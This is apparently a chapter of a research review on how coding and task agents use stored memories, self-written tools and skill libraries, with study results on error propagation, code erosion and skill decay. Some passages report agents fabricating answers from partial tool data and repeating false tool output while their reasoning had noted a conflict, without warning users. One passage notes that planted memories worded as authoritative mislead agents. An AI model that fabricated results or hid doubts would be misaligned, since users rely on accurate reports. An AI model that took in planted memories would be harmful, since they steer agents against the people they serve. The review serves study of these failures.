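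A lesson can be true when an agent learns it and become false later, and checking its source won't reveal the error. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes such a case in a benchmark of small games whose rules the player has to discover. In one game, the control that brings two markers together on level 4 is reversed on level 5 and reversed again on level 6. In all three of its runs, Claude Opus 5 used the level 4 direction on level 5. In one run, it corrected the stored direction, used the correction on level 6, and was wrong again. In the other two, it replaced the fixed direction with a setting it had to supply each time. On level 6 of those runs, it tried both values and found the right one within a few actions.

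### How a deleted error can come back

Stored trajectories can pass on errors too. Xiong and colleagues gave each of their agents a small starting memory and compared four rules for adding new runs to it. The table shows the success rates.

| Rule for adding runs | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Add every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
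| Add runs that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Add runs that match the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The first two agents clearly performed worse when they stored every run than when they added no new ones. Xiong and colleagues then had the driving agent retrieve the same records with its own outputs replaced by the correct ones, and its performance improved at once. When the agent stored every run, the gap between the two versions also grew over time, which is good evidence that old errors were causing new ones. Raw trajectories beat lessons in Zhang and colleagues' puzzle experiments, but those trajectories contained correct solutions, which an agent can't count on if it can't tell its good runs from its bad ones.

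Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a less direct route, which they call error reproduction. A false lesson influences what the agent does, the agent stores the resulting trajectory, and a model later draws the same false lesson from that trajectory:

$$s_{\text{parent}} \rightarrow e \rightarrow H \rightarrow s_{\text{candidate}}$$

Here $s_{\text{parent}}$ is the old lesson, *e* the trajectory it influenced, *H* the set of trajectories that the model reads later, and $s_{\text{candidate}}$ the new lesson. Deleting the old lesson does not remove its influence, because *e* is still in memory, along with any lessons a model has already drawn from it. In the date parser example, suppose someone deletes the lesson "the parser is reliable". Thursday's trajectory still shows the agent deleting every order with a shipping date before its order date, then continuing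 without trouble. A model reading it could easily write a new lesson that recommends the filter.

Wang and colleagues write the chance that a harmful lesson leads to another in memory as a product of three factors, *qαη*. Here *q* is the chance that a new lesson draws on a trajectory whose prompt contained a harmful lesson, *α* is the chance that the new lesson is then harmful too, and *η* is the chance that the memory keeps it. Removing trajectories affected by harmful lessons would lower *q*, and a good test for new lessons would lower *η*. The formula covers one new lesson at a time and does not show how fast errors multiply.

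Their remedy, Anti-Persistence, sets *η* to zero by storing no lessons. It keeps trajectories and their outcomes, and for each task it retrieves about five trajectories from similar tasks. It either shows them to the agent unchanged or has a model turn them into guidance, which can be a set of actions to imitate, an overall strategy or a list of mistakes to avoid. After the task it discards the guidance. To choose among these four options, it looks up the ten most similar past attempts and picks the option *μ* with the highest score:

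$$\hat{r}(\mu) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n_\mu}}$$

The first term is the option's average success in those attempts, with more weight on similar and recent ones and a small deduction for writing guidance. The second term gives a bonus to an option that the agent has rarely tried. In this term, *n* is the number of attempts looked up, $n_\mu$ is the number that used the option, and the constant *c* sets the size of the bonus.

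Wang and colleagues ran agents using three open models through ten rounds of 50 training tasks on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, and tested them on separate tasks after each round. The table shows average success after the tenth round.

| What the agent stores | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Lessons | 49.0% |
| Trajectories and lessons | 49.3% |
| Trajectories | 53.5% |
| Trajectories, with temporary guidance (Anti-Persistence) | 59.9% |

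The paper's title makes a stronger claim than these results support. Agents with stored lessons did better than agents with no memory in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, though they did worse than agents with stored trajectories in seven. The closest comparison used the same kind of guidance and changed only whether the agent kept it. Discarding it was better in all four settings tested. With Llama 4 Scout on ALFWorld, the agent succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded the guidance and 26.7% when it stored it. With the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, the figures were 96.0% and 92.7%.

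This comparison shows that storing guidance did harm, but not that error reproduction was the cause, because a stored lesson can also mislead an agent directly when the agent reuses it on an unsuitable task. The evidence for the loop itself is an association. Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson as harmful if test runs that retrieved it had a success rate at least five points lower than runs that did not. In most of the six settings, lessons with a flagged parent were flagged more often than other lessons, by as much as 55 points. But an agent may retrieve certain lessons mainly on hard tasks. Those lessons, and any that a model later draws from the same tasks, would then look harmful even if they were all true. The audit also does not report group sizes, so readers cannot tell how much of the gap is due to chance.

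Two controlled studies in the paper's appendices test the effect of lessons but not the loop. In the first, GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of skills for AppWorld, one correct and one with a false rule. Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 23% of 30 tasks with no skills, 40% with the correct ones and 20% with the false ones. It solved only about one task fewer with the false skills than with none, which is too small a difference to mean much.

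The second study used WebShop. Success rose from 38.7% to 46.0% when GPT-5.5 screened each new lesson before the agent stored it. But when Wang and colleagues added the screened lessons to Anti-Persistence, success fell from 56.0% to 44.0%, perhaps because the lessons competed with guidance written for the task.

### Irrelevant and competing memories

Agents can retrieve the wrong memory even when every memory in the store is true. Hu, Long and Wang (2026), in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, trained an agent on 200 ALFWorld tasks of the form "put X in Y" and then on 200 of the form "put a clean X in Y". The instructions look almost the same, but the second kind of task also requires cleaning the object. An agent that stored raw trajectories solved 80.5% of the second kind when trained only on those, but 71.0% when trained on the first kind beforehand. The older trajectories were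 examples of picking up an object and putting it down without cleaning it.

The earlier training lowered success by 26.1 points on the hard tasks, which the agent could not solve without memory, while success on the rest rose by 4.6 points. Regression would not capture any of this harm because it counts only tasks that the agent solves without memory, so the harm appears instead as a smaller gain.

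Distilled lessons carried over better than raw trajectories. With lessons, the same earlier training raised success on the second kind of task from 65.5% to 72.0%. Trajectories had started far ahead, and their final score was still only a point lower. Raw trajectories are therefore most useful when new tasks closely resemble old ones, and riskier when the resemblance is superficial.

Retrieval is hard to improve. *A Benchmark for Procedural Memory Retrieval in Language Agents* (2025) found that the usual method of turning text into numbers treats a procedure as an unordered collection of words, so it can hardly distinguish "clean the mug, then put it away" from the reverse. The method's retrieval score fell from 84% on familiar objects to 59% on new ones. In *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), coding agents did worse when a model chose the best three of 20 candidate memories, or rewrote the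 memories to suit the task, than when memories were retrieved by simple similarity. This is probably because nobody can tell at the start of a long task what the agent will need to know later.

Clutter makes the problem worse, and *LifeMem* (2026) reduced clutter by grouping trajectories with a similar structure. But how memories relate to one another seems to matter more than how many there are. *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested travel-planning cases in which newer information had replaced older information. It added as many as eight further memories, which were neutral, were unrelated, repeated the old information, or directly conflicted with the new information. The neutral and unrelated memories made little difference, but the repetitions and conflicts often stopped the agent from adopting the update.

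Ding and colleagues separate two ways for this to happen:

$$\Pr(A) = \Pr(T)\,\Pr(A \mid T)$$

*T* means that the search returns the right memory, and *A* means that the agent also answers correctly. The study's agent saw only the top three results, so three copies of an old hotel preference could keep the new one out of its prompt, which lowers the first factor. If both preferences appear, the agent may still follow the old one, which lowers the second. Better search helps only with the first problem. Outsiders can exploit the same weakness by planting memories. In this study, false updates worded as permanent or authoritative misled agents more than ones that were merely recent.

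Old memories can also narrow what an agent tries. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found that in long AI research tasks, retained experience sometimes kept an agent committed to an early misjudgement, or to a fairly good approach when starting fresh would have led to a better one.

Deleting unhelpful records works if the agent has reliable external feedback. Xiong and colleagues removed records that the agent had retrieved several times with poor results. When they used known answers to judge the results, the hospital agent's accuracy rose from 38.9% to 42.7%. A rule that also considered how often the agent used each record did equally well with 248 records instead of 1,012. But when a language model judged the results, removing records with a poor history lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%.

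### How much memory an agent can use

Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, found that giving an agent only a few well-tested lessons was not the best approach, even if irrelevant memories do harm. They built a memory system for IBM's products that draws one to three lessons from each run and merges only those that amount to the same advice. The number of lessons behind each resulting guideline is called its support.

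DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 79.8% of 168 AppWorld tasks without memory, 82.7% with a short list of 12 guidelines, and 89.3% with all 191. Of those 191, 144 each came from a single lesson, the kind of detail that a short summary leaves out. The weaker gpt-oss-120b solved 39.9% without memory, 51.2% with all 199 of its guidelines, and 55.4% with about 29 selected for each task.

Jayaram and colleagues conclude that the right amount of memory depends on the model. The result for DeepSeek-V3.2 is fairly secure, since its first and last scores differ by 16 tasks. But gpt-oss-120b solved only seven more tasks with a small selection of guidelines. The researchers treat differences below about five tasks as noise, and they chose the best setting using the same tasks they report. Each model also wrote its own guidelines, so the weaker model may have done better with fewer because its guidelines were worse,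 rather than because it could handle less advice. All five models that received all their guidelines solved at least as many tasks as they did without memory.

A guideline could have high support and still be wrong. Support counts how often a model has drawn a lesson, and a model that makes the same wrong assumption in every run will draw the same wrong lesson each time. One well-supported guideline was to keep requesting pages until one contained fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the default was 5. When it received five items, it concluded that this was the last page and stopped, failing a task it had solved without memory. Engineers rewrote the guideline by hand so that the agent would set the limit explicitly and continue until a page came back empty, and the agent then solved the task. The system had no way to find the fault automatically, and Jayaram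 and colleagues say they would not run such a memory unattended without some check on correctness.

Similarity also did not predict which tasks would benefit. The retrieved guidelines had an average similarity of 0.463 to tasks that improved and 0.468 to tasks that got worse. This may be partly because many of these changes were due to chance. About 32 of the 168 tasks changed from success to failure or the reverse between identical runs of DeepSeek-V3.2, while the total number of successes hardly changed.

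A test can also miss a real benefit. The first test of the memory in CUGA, IBM's multi-agent assistant, found no significant effect on 50 tasks, but the team later discovered that a software fault had prevented the agent from saving anything. In tests with the fault repaired and GLM-5.3-Flash as the model, average success on AppWorld over two runs rose from 87.8% to 93.2%.

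## What happens when an agent depends on code it wrote itself?

An agent that depends on its own code runs three risks. The code may be wrong. The agent, which normally sees only the output, may accept a wrong result without checking it. And code that works may become so tangled that the agent makes mistakes when it adds a feature. Better tests reduce the number of faulty tools, but they don't make an agent more sceptical of the results or its code easier to extend.

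### Tools that run but give wrong answers

In *Tool-Genesis*, Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models to write tools from a plain description of what users needed. The models had to design each tool's inputs as well as write its code. The benchmark covers 86 servers (programs that each offer a set of related tools) with a total of 508 tools. Its 9,441 unit tests, which the models never saw, call a tool with set inputs and compare the output with a known answer.

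When GPT-5.1 wrote everything in one pass, 76% of its servers started and responded. But only 28% of its tools passed the tests by a relaxed standard, and 16% by a strict one that included boundary cases and invalid inputs. Working in one pass made the task harder, because the model could not run its code and fix what broke. Some tools may also have failed because their inputs differed from those the tests expected. Still, the gap is wide enough to show that a tool that runs without an error may well be wrong.

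### Why a crash does less harm than a plausible answer

When a tool crashes, the agent is delayed, but the error message gives it a reason to look for another way. It has no such reason when a tool returns a wrong answer that looks right. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, measured the difference by making tools fail on purpose. Four agents worked on 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server. In each of 2,100 runs, one tool failed in one of nine ways, and every task had another route to the answer. Kaynar and colleagues counted an answer as fabricated if the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact, and as an honest failure if it gave no result or reported that the data was unavailable. The table shows four of the nine faults.

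| What the tool returned | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data, with no error | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Corrupted data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| A timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| A refusal for lack of permission | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

In one run, the agent had to add up a company's revenue but received only half the rows. It added those and reported $32,000 as the full total. The correct figure was $48,750.

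A refusal does less harm only in that it rarely leads to a false answer, since it often stops the agent from finishing the task, as the last row shows. The faults also differ in how easy they are to get around. A timeout, for example, goes away half the time if the agent tries again. To control for this, Kaynar and colleagues made the same tool fail at the same point and varied only the content it returned. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, 19.8% with an empty result, and 16.0% with an explicit refusal. They also answered correctly more often after a refusal (60.5%) than after partial data (42.0%).

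The agents rarely questioned bad data. After receiving partial or corrupted results, they repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs. An instruction never to invent values lowered fabrication across all faults from 17.3% to 13.7%, but it didn't lower the rate for partial data, because an agent that treats its data as complete doesn't treat its answer as invented. Adding a second model to monitor the agent cut the overall rate to 10.8%, but the rate with partial data was still 32.1%. The monitor stepped in during a run only after an error. Its final check looked for values that no tool had returned, and a total calculated from half the rows passes that check.

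None of the four agents used a frontier model. The most reliable agent, DeepSeek-V4, fabricated an answer in 5.5% of all runs, but in 27.2% of the runs with partial data.

In the date parser example, the switch to day-first dates did harm by preventing a crash. Without it, the parser would have stopped at 25/03/2026, and the agent would have discovered that the British file used another format. Self-written tools can also make hidden failures visible. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Live-SWE-agent* that sed, a standard command for editing text, reports success even when it finds nothing to replace. Their agent wrote an editing tool that prints a warning when that happens.

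### Agents that doubt a result but report it anyway

An agent may accept a tool's wrong output even when it could have worked out the right answer itself. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a web search, a sub-agent that summarises documents, and a code executor. They then replaced the relevant part of each tool's output with false but plausible content. They measured how often this content reached the final answer (the adoption rate) and how often it did so on questions the model had answered correctly without the tool (the override rate).

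| Tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The code executor is the closest of these to a self-written tool, because it ran a program that the model had written. It correctly ran programs for calculations such as a division or a logarithm, but the experimenters then multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign half the time. When they used factors between about 2 and 101, the models still reported the false number 24.5% of the time.

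The models differed widely in how often they accepted altered results. OpenAI's four GPT models solved between 85% and 94% of the problems without the executor, yet accepted between 49% and 60% of the altered results on the problems they could solve. Gemini 3.7 Flash accepted 7%, so a model can be good at using tools without accepting everything they return. Stronger models also had this problem with web search. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each adopted about half of the false search results.

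Many models had noticed that something was wrong. Yang and colleagues could read the full reasoning of two Qwen models. When these models reported a false number from the executor, their reasoning had mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of runs, respectively, and had stated the correct value in 73% and 64%. Yet across all the models, only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated false content from the search or the executor warned the user. Similarly, in the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, agents reacted to a problem but kept the false belief behind it.

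Six of the models adopted 40.2% of the altered results when they came from the executor, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same output. The two conditions also differed in which tools the models could use, so trust in tools may not explain the whole gap. Telling the models to check doubtful results with further tool calls lowered adoption from 40.2% to 30.4%, and it did not reduce accuracy when the tool was working properly.

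In both studies, the experimenters supplied the tools and caused the faults, so these rates don't apply directly to tools that agents write. An agent that distrusts its own script can open it and look for the bug, which should make errors easier to find. But the models in Yang and colleagues' experiment often had a correct answer of their own that contradicted the tool. If an agent misunderstands a task and then writes a tool for it, the tool's output will match what the agent expects, leaving no contradiction to notice. The studies do support the narrower conclusion that a wrong result doesn't reliably lead an agent to check it.

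### How working code becomes harder to extend

A tool that works also has to keep working as it is changed. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 36 programming problems that grow in stages, called checkpoints, with 196 in total. In one problem, the agent first writes a program that searches Python files for a piece of text. Later checkpoints add more programming languages, searches based on code structure, and automatic corrections. The instructions describe only what the program must do, and the agent decides how to organise it.

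At each checkpoint, the agent receives the new requirements and the code it wrote before, but not the earlier conversation, so any harm from its earlier work must come through the code. This separates the problem from self-conditioning and context rot, which depend on what is in the context window. The agent also never sees the benchmark's tests or their results.

Orlanski and colleagues measured how tangled the code was by calculating its structural erosion, which is the share of a program's complexity that sits in overly complex functions. They first give each function *f* a mass:

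$$\text{mass}(f) = CC(f) \times \sqrt{SLOC(f)}$$

Here *SLOC* is the number of lines of code, and *CC* is the cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through the function. It is roughly the number of decisions, such as "if" statements, plus one. Erosion is then the mass of all functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the mass of all functions:

$$\text{Erosion} = \frac{\sum_{f:\,CC(f) > 10} \text{mass}(f)}{\sum_{f} \text{mass}(f)}$$

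Suppose an agent has a search program with three functions and must add support for a new language, which requires six more decisions. It can add them to the existing search function or put them in a new one.

| Function | Before the change | Decisions added to the search function | Decisions in a new function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load the rules | *CC* 4, 25 lines, mass 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Search the files | *CC* 9, 36 lines, mass 54 | *CC* 15, 64 lines, mass 120 | 54 |
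| Print the results | *CC* 6, 16 lines, mass 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Handle the new language | – | – | *CC* 7, 25 lines, mass 35 |
| **Erosion** | **0** | **120/164 = 0.73** | **0** |

Both versions could pass the same tests today, but the next change to the search function will be harder in the version with 15 paths. The example also shows a weakness of the measure in small programs, where one function crossing the threshold can move the score from 0 to 0.73.

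Erosion rose in 77% of the runs by 15 models, and verbosity, the share of lines that are redundant or duplicated, rose in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 began with a 38-line main function that used a standard library to read the user's options. By the eighth and last checkpoint, the function had 240 lines and its complexity had risen from 13 to 92. The model had dropped the library and written nearly identical code for each of seven options.

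Human code also becomes more tangled, but less so. Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents' programs with 473 open-source Python projects. Average erosion was 0.68 for the agents and 0.34 for the projects. Among the projects with enough history to compare, erosion rose in 53%. Erosion grew five times as fast per checkpoint in the agents' code as per sampled change in the human code. This comparison is rough, because a checkpoint and a sampled change can involve very different amounts of work, and the agents' programs were all new while many of the projects had been maintained for years.

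Asking for better code improved quality at the start more than it slowed the later decline. One prompt listed bad habits to avoid, and another required a plan before any coding. With the list of bad habits, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Code quality still declined as the problems went on, except with GPT-5.4 and the list, where it improved slightly. The two prompts raised costs by an average of 12%.

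The evidence that tangled code makes agents fail is weak. Erosion at one checkpoint had almost no correlation with the share of tests passed at the next (−0.02) and only a small one with the next checkpoint's cost (0.17). The number of lines of code predicted both better (−0.21 and 0.50). Between the start and end of a problem, the average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled, and the share of checkpoints at which agents met the main requirements fell from 64.6% to 35.5%, but this may be because later checkpoints are harder rather than because the code is more tangled. To separate these explanations, experimenters could give some agents a clean version of the code partway through and compare their results with those of agents that continue from their own code.

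### Why the scores on SlopCodeBench are so low

The benchmark has three scores. The core score counts a checkpoint as passed if the program does what the instructions state or show. The isolated score also requires the program to handle errors and unstated edge cases in the new features. The strict score also requires it to pass every test from earlier checkpoints. The table gives results from the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page as of November 2026.

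| Model | Core | Isolated | Strict | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.4% | 31.6% | 16.3% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.8% | 28.1% | 14.8% | 0.49 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 29.6% | 14.3% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.9% | 32.1% | 14.3% | 0.66 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 72.5% | 27.6% | 13.3% | 0.47 |

The strict score is severe because an early failure counts again at every later checkpoint until the agent fixes it. Suppose an agent overlooks a rare case at the second of five checkpoints, never fixes it, and gets everything else right. It can still score five out of five on the core measure, and it scores four out of five on the isolated one. But its strict score is one out of five, because the test for that rare case keeps failing. The agent doesn't learn of the failure, so it has no particular reason to go back and fix it.

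GPT-6 Astra met the core requirements at 136 of the 196 checkpoints. At 74 of those, it failed another test of the new features. At 30 more, it passed every new test but failed an old one, either because an earlier mistake was still there or because the new code had broken something. It passed every test at the remaining 32. Missed details in new features therefore caused it to fail more checkpoints than old problems did, but it still failed an old test at about half of the checkpoints where it passed every new one.

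GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.5 by only three checkpoints on the strict score, and it ran at a higher effort setting. Its code was much less verbose, scoring 0.16 against 0.32 for GPT-5.5 and an average of 0.19 for the human projects, but its erosion was slightly higher. At least for this pair of models, the newer one repeats itself less but still puts too much into single functions.

### Tools written during a task

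A capable agent can benefit from writing its own tools. Live-SWE-agent, the system that wrote the editing tool with the warning, starts with only a basic command line and fixes bugs in real software projects. After every step, it reminds the model to consider whether a new tool would help. One of its tools searches code, skipping irrelevant folders and showing at most 20 matches to keep the context short. Another, which the agent needed for one bug, displays library records stored in a specialised format.

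On 500 problems from SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 70.6% with the basic command line and 75.4% when it could also write tools. Gemini 3 Pro improved from 74.2% to 77.4%. But on a sample of 50 problems, the small model GPT-5-Nano dropped from 44% to 14%. Xia, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5-Nano didn't understand why it should create tools and often got stuck in a loop, so its score fell more because of the effort of making tools than because of errors in them.

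These gains are little evidence of how agents perform when they rely on their own code for a long time. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) notes that Live-SWE-agent mainly reuses a tool in later steps of the same problem. A bad tool can therefore spoil one repair but not later ones. An agent that keeps its tools between problems, or saves them as code inside a skill, needs better evidence that they work.

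### Tools checked against known answers

*Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that diagnoses alarms at a loading dock in an Amazon warehouse. An alarm might go off, for example, when a robot stands idle because a conveyor is blocked. The agent follows a written procedure with 44 decision points, each a question about the warehouse's data. It used to write new code to answer every question each time an alarm went off. Now a model writes a tool for each question in advance, and the agent calls those tools.

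Besides the procedure, the model that writes the tools gets a record of another agent working through three real cases, including the code it used, the data it received and whether it got the right answer. The system then tests each new tool on 100 to 200 cases with known answers. A model diagnoses any failures and the tool-writing model rewrites the code, for up to three rounds. The table shows how often the finished tool got every case right in a separate set.

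| What the tool-maker had | GLM-4.7 | GLM-4.7 Flash (smaller) |
|---|---|---|
| The written procedure | 75.7% | 56.4% |
| Procedure and worked cases | 84.9% | 60.4% |
| Procedure, testing and repair | 89.3% | 58.7% |
| All of these | 94.5% | 65.8% |

Testing and repair added 13.6 points for GLM-4.7 when it had only the procedure, and 9.6 points when it also had the worked cases. The smaller model gained little from testing alone, perhaps because it couldn't turn a list of failures into a correct repair. A tool passed only if it was right on every case, and GLM-4.7's failed tools usually missed only one to three cases out of about 200.

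The finished tools made the whole agent more accurate. On 1,500 past alarms, its error rate fell from 2.8% to 1.8% with one model and from 1.7% to 0.8% with another. When the agent wrote new code each time, it sometimes used the wrong measurement or misreported a correct result. A fixed tool prevents both errors. Typical response time also fell by 42%. The agent has since used the tools on more than 5,000 live alarms.

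This is good evidence that self-written tools can be dependable, but the conditions were favourable. Each tool answers one narrow question with "true", "false" or "no data". Experts had specified the correct logic for the known answers, and people review new versions before the agent uses them. An agent that invents tools for a new job has none of these advantages. The survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) raises a similar issue about agents that rewrite their own harness. One such agent, the Darwin Gödel Machine, keeps an archive of modified versions of itself that have done well on a benchmark, so the quality of the archive is limited by the quality of the benchmark.

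### When a test repeats the code's mistake

Without known answers to check against, an agent has to write its own tests, and it may make the same mistake in the test and the code. If 04/03/2026 means 4 March but the agent reads it as 3 April, it will write a parser that returns 3 April and a test that expects 3 April. The test will pass despite the misunderstanding, though it can still catch a crash or a typing error.

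Kujanpää and colleagues encountered a similar problem while developing their tools. One tool had to return "true" when there were no violations, but models kept adding a condition that the count must be above zero. The agent that worked through the sample cases made the same mistake, so comparing its answer with the tool's would have suggested that both were right. The known answer showed that both were wrong, and the tool-maker then removed the condition.

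An agent can reduce this problem by making many attempts and comparing them. In a version of the Amazon system without known answers, the model wrote ten candidate tools for each question and took a majority vote on what the answers should be, while other models reviewed the work. This produced a fully correct tool 91.6% of the time, close to the 94.5% with known answers. With only one candidate, the rate was 8.6 points lower. The comparison favors the version without known answers, because it had help from two stronger Claude models. Voting fails if most attempts share the same misunderstanding.

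Checking tools against known answers also has limits. Three of the four most troublesome questions involved rare inputs, such as missing values, that neither the procedure nor the test cases covered. On the fourth, the repairs made the tool worse. The first version correctly averaged the data over five minutes, but it had a small error at the edge of that period and failed six cases. The model replaced it with a simple ten-minute average, which failed fewer cases but no longer followed the procedure. When Kujanpää and colleagues added the missing cases and clarified the procedure, a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote fully correct tools 99.9% of the time.

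Another tool passed its offline tests but gave wrong answers in use. The procedure required a check for currently active events, but the live data gave a running total of all events so far, so the tool returned "true" far too often without producing an error. A monitoring agent caught the mistake when it reviewed the tool's logged answers in bulk and noticed the high rate of "true".

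## Why do libraries of self-written skills lose value?

When a model rewrites a skill without evidence of how well the skill works, it tends to replace the useful details with advice any model would give. Much the same happens to an agent's lessons, but rewriting skills can lose more because many of them come from human experts. A whole library can also get worse when the agent deletes skills it will need again, collects overlapping ones or picks the wrong one for a task. Yet agents in several 2026 experiments did improve their skills, mostly by learning from runs scored by something other than the model.

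### Voyager

Voyager, a Minecraft agent from 2023, shows how a library can keep out skills that don't work. According to Jiang and colleagues' review of agent skills, Voyager set itself increasingly complex tasks, and when it succeeded at a new one, the solution became a candidate for the library. They classify the check on each skill as self-verification, while Li (2026), in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, lists it as a unit test. Either way, the skill was code that had already run in the game, where it's easy to tell whether, for example, a routine for making a pickaxe has produced one.

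Many later agents write their skills as instructions in ordinary language, for jobs such as analysing a company's accounts. An agent can save these instructions without running anything, so a false sentence causes no error.

### Skills written from a model's own knowledge

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much skills help agents on 84 automatically graded tasks from 11 fields. Agents worked with no skills, with curated skills that human reviewers had checked, or with skills they had written themselves. Across seven combinations of model and harness, curated skills raised the average pass rate by 16.2 points, to 40.6%. Five of these combinations were also tested with self-written skills, and scored 1.3 points lower than with no skills. Curated skills raised the pass rate of the same five by 16.5 points.

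A loss of 1.3 points is about one task in 84, so the self-written skills were useless on average rather than clearly harmful. The results varied by model. GPT-5.2 lost 5.6 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.4.

Agents had to write down relevant procedures before they began the task, so these skills drew only on what the agents already knew. Some were too vague. In one, the agent wrote that it should use pandas, a standard tool for data analysis, but named none of the commands it would need. In specialised fields such as manufacturing, agents often didn't realise that they lacked specialist knowledge. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can teach itself by writing down what it knows, not whether it can learn from its own work.

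Curated skills didn't always help either. They lowered the pass rate on 16 of the 84 tasks, and the average gain ranged from 4.5 points in software engineering to 51.9 in healthcare. Li and colleagues suggest that skills help most in fields that a model's training covers poorly.

### Thirty rewrites without feedback

In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave six models skills written by experts and told them to find problems and improve the text. The models saw the skill and a one-sentence description of its topic, but no task, run or score. They revised each skill for thirty rounds, each time starting from the previous version, and then an agent using the same model worked with the result.

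Guo and colleagues used a later version of SkillsBench with 87 tasks. Curated skills add 16.6 points in that version across 18 combinations of model and harness, so good skills still helped after the benchmark grew. The study also used LogicBench, a set of logic questions, and MedCalc-Bench, which asks for medical calculations based on patients' notes. In both, the model reads the whole skill and answers in one step. The table shows averages for the six models.

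| Test | No skill | Expert's skill | After 1 rewrite | After 30 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | Not tested | 40.2% | 33.1% | 25.7% |
| LogicBench | About 71% | 86.2% | 81.0% | 71.4% |
| MedCalc-Bench | 81.1% | 89.7% | 84.8% | 78.7% |

On SkillsBench, the pass rate fell by 7.1 points after one rewrite and by 14.6 points after thirty. All six models ended with lower scores on all three tests. On the two tests that included a no-skill condition, thirty rewrites removed all the benefit of the expert-written skills.

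The SkillsBench figures are noisy because most agents tried each task only once, and one task is worth more than a point. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 23.0 points in the main test but an average of 13.2 when Guo and colleagues repeated the full test sixteen times. Using the second figure would reduce the six-model average from 14.6 to about 13 points. The decline is still well established, since the rewritten skills did worse in all sixteen repeats. Luna also solved 14 tasks at least once with the expert's skill but never in sixteen attempts with the rewritten one, while the reverse happened on only two tasks.

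Nearly half of the loss came from the first rewrite, so the finding is relevant even though few people would have a skill rewritten thirty times regardless of whether anything was wrong with it. Some real systems also change skills without testing them. Guo and colleagues give the example of Hermes Agent, which does so by default.

### Which details disappear

When a model rewrites a skill without feedback, it can draw only on the existing text and on what it would say about the topic, which Guo and colleagues call the model's prior. To sample this prior, they had each model write ten skills from the one-sentence topic alone. They then split an expert's skill on the same topic into items, such as list entries, paragraphs and blocks of code. For each item, a judge model counted how many of the ten drafts contained it and checked whether the rewritten skill kept its full meaning.

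The model can reliably supply any item that appears in all ten drafts, but an item that appears in none probably depends on the expert. In the date parser example, an expert's skill might include instructions to check the data before adding it up and to read the British branch's dates with the day first. Any model would produce the first instruction, but only someone who knew the branch would write the second.

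After thirty rewrites, 84.2% of the items found in all ten drafts had survived, compared with 23.1% of those found in none. The items found in all ten drafts are the ones the model supplies most reliably. Among all items found in at least one draft, the survival rate was lower, at about 65%.

One reason for the gap is that a model can restore a general point at any time, because it would have written it anyway. On SkillsBench, among items that disappeared in the first rewrite, 30% of those that had appeared in at least one draft were back by the thirtieth, compared with 6% of those that had appeared in none. Most of the loss also came early, with the first rewrite removing about half of the items that only the expert had supplied. Some expert details survive rewriting much better than others. If every round had removed half of what was left, fewer than 2% would have remained after six rounds,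 but 19% were still there after thirty.

A model may leave an item out of its drafts even though it could state it if asked. But ten drafts seem to be enough to find what a model leaves out. When GPT-5.6 Luna wrote thirty more, they contained the missing items only 1.1% of the time. Using a different model for the rewriting is unlikely to help much, since 82% of the items missing from one model's drafts were also missing from another's.

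### Putting the details back

Guo and colleagues restored the missing items to the skills from round thirty to test whether their absence had caused the decline. They first removed any weakened or altered versions of those items so that the restored text would not contradict the rest.

| What they restored | SkillsBench | LogicBench | MedCalc-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (skill after 30 rewrites) | 25.7% | 71.4% | 78.7% |
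| Lost items found in at least one draft | 30.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Lost items found in no draft | 34.5% | 80.4% | 83.1% |
| All lost items | 35.8% | 80.6% | 84.4% |
| Expert's original skill, for comparison | 40.2% | 86.2% | 89.7% |

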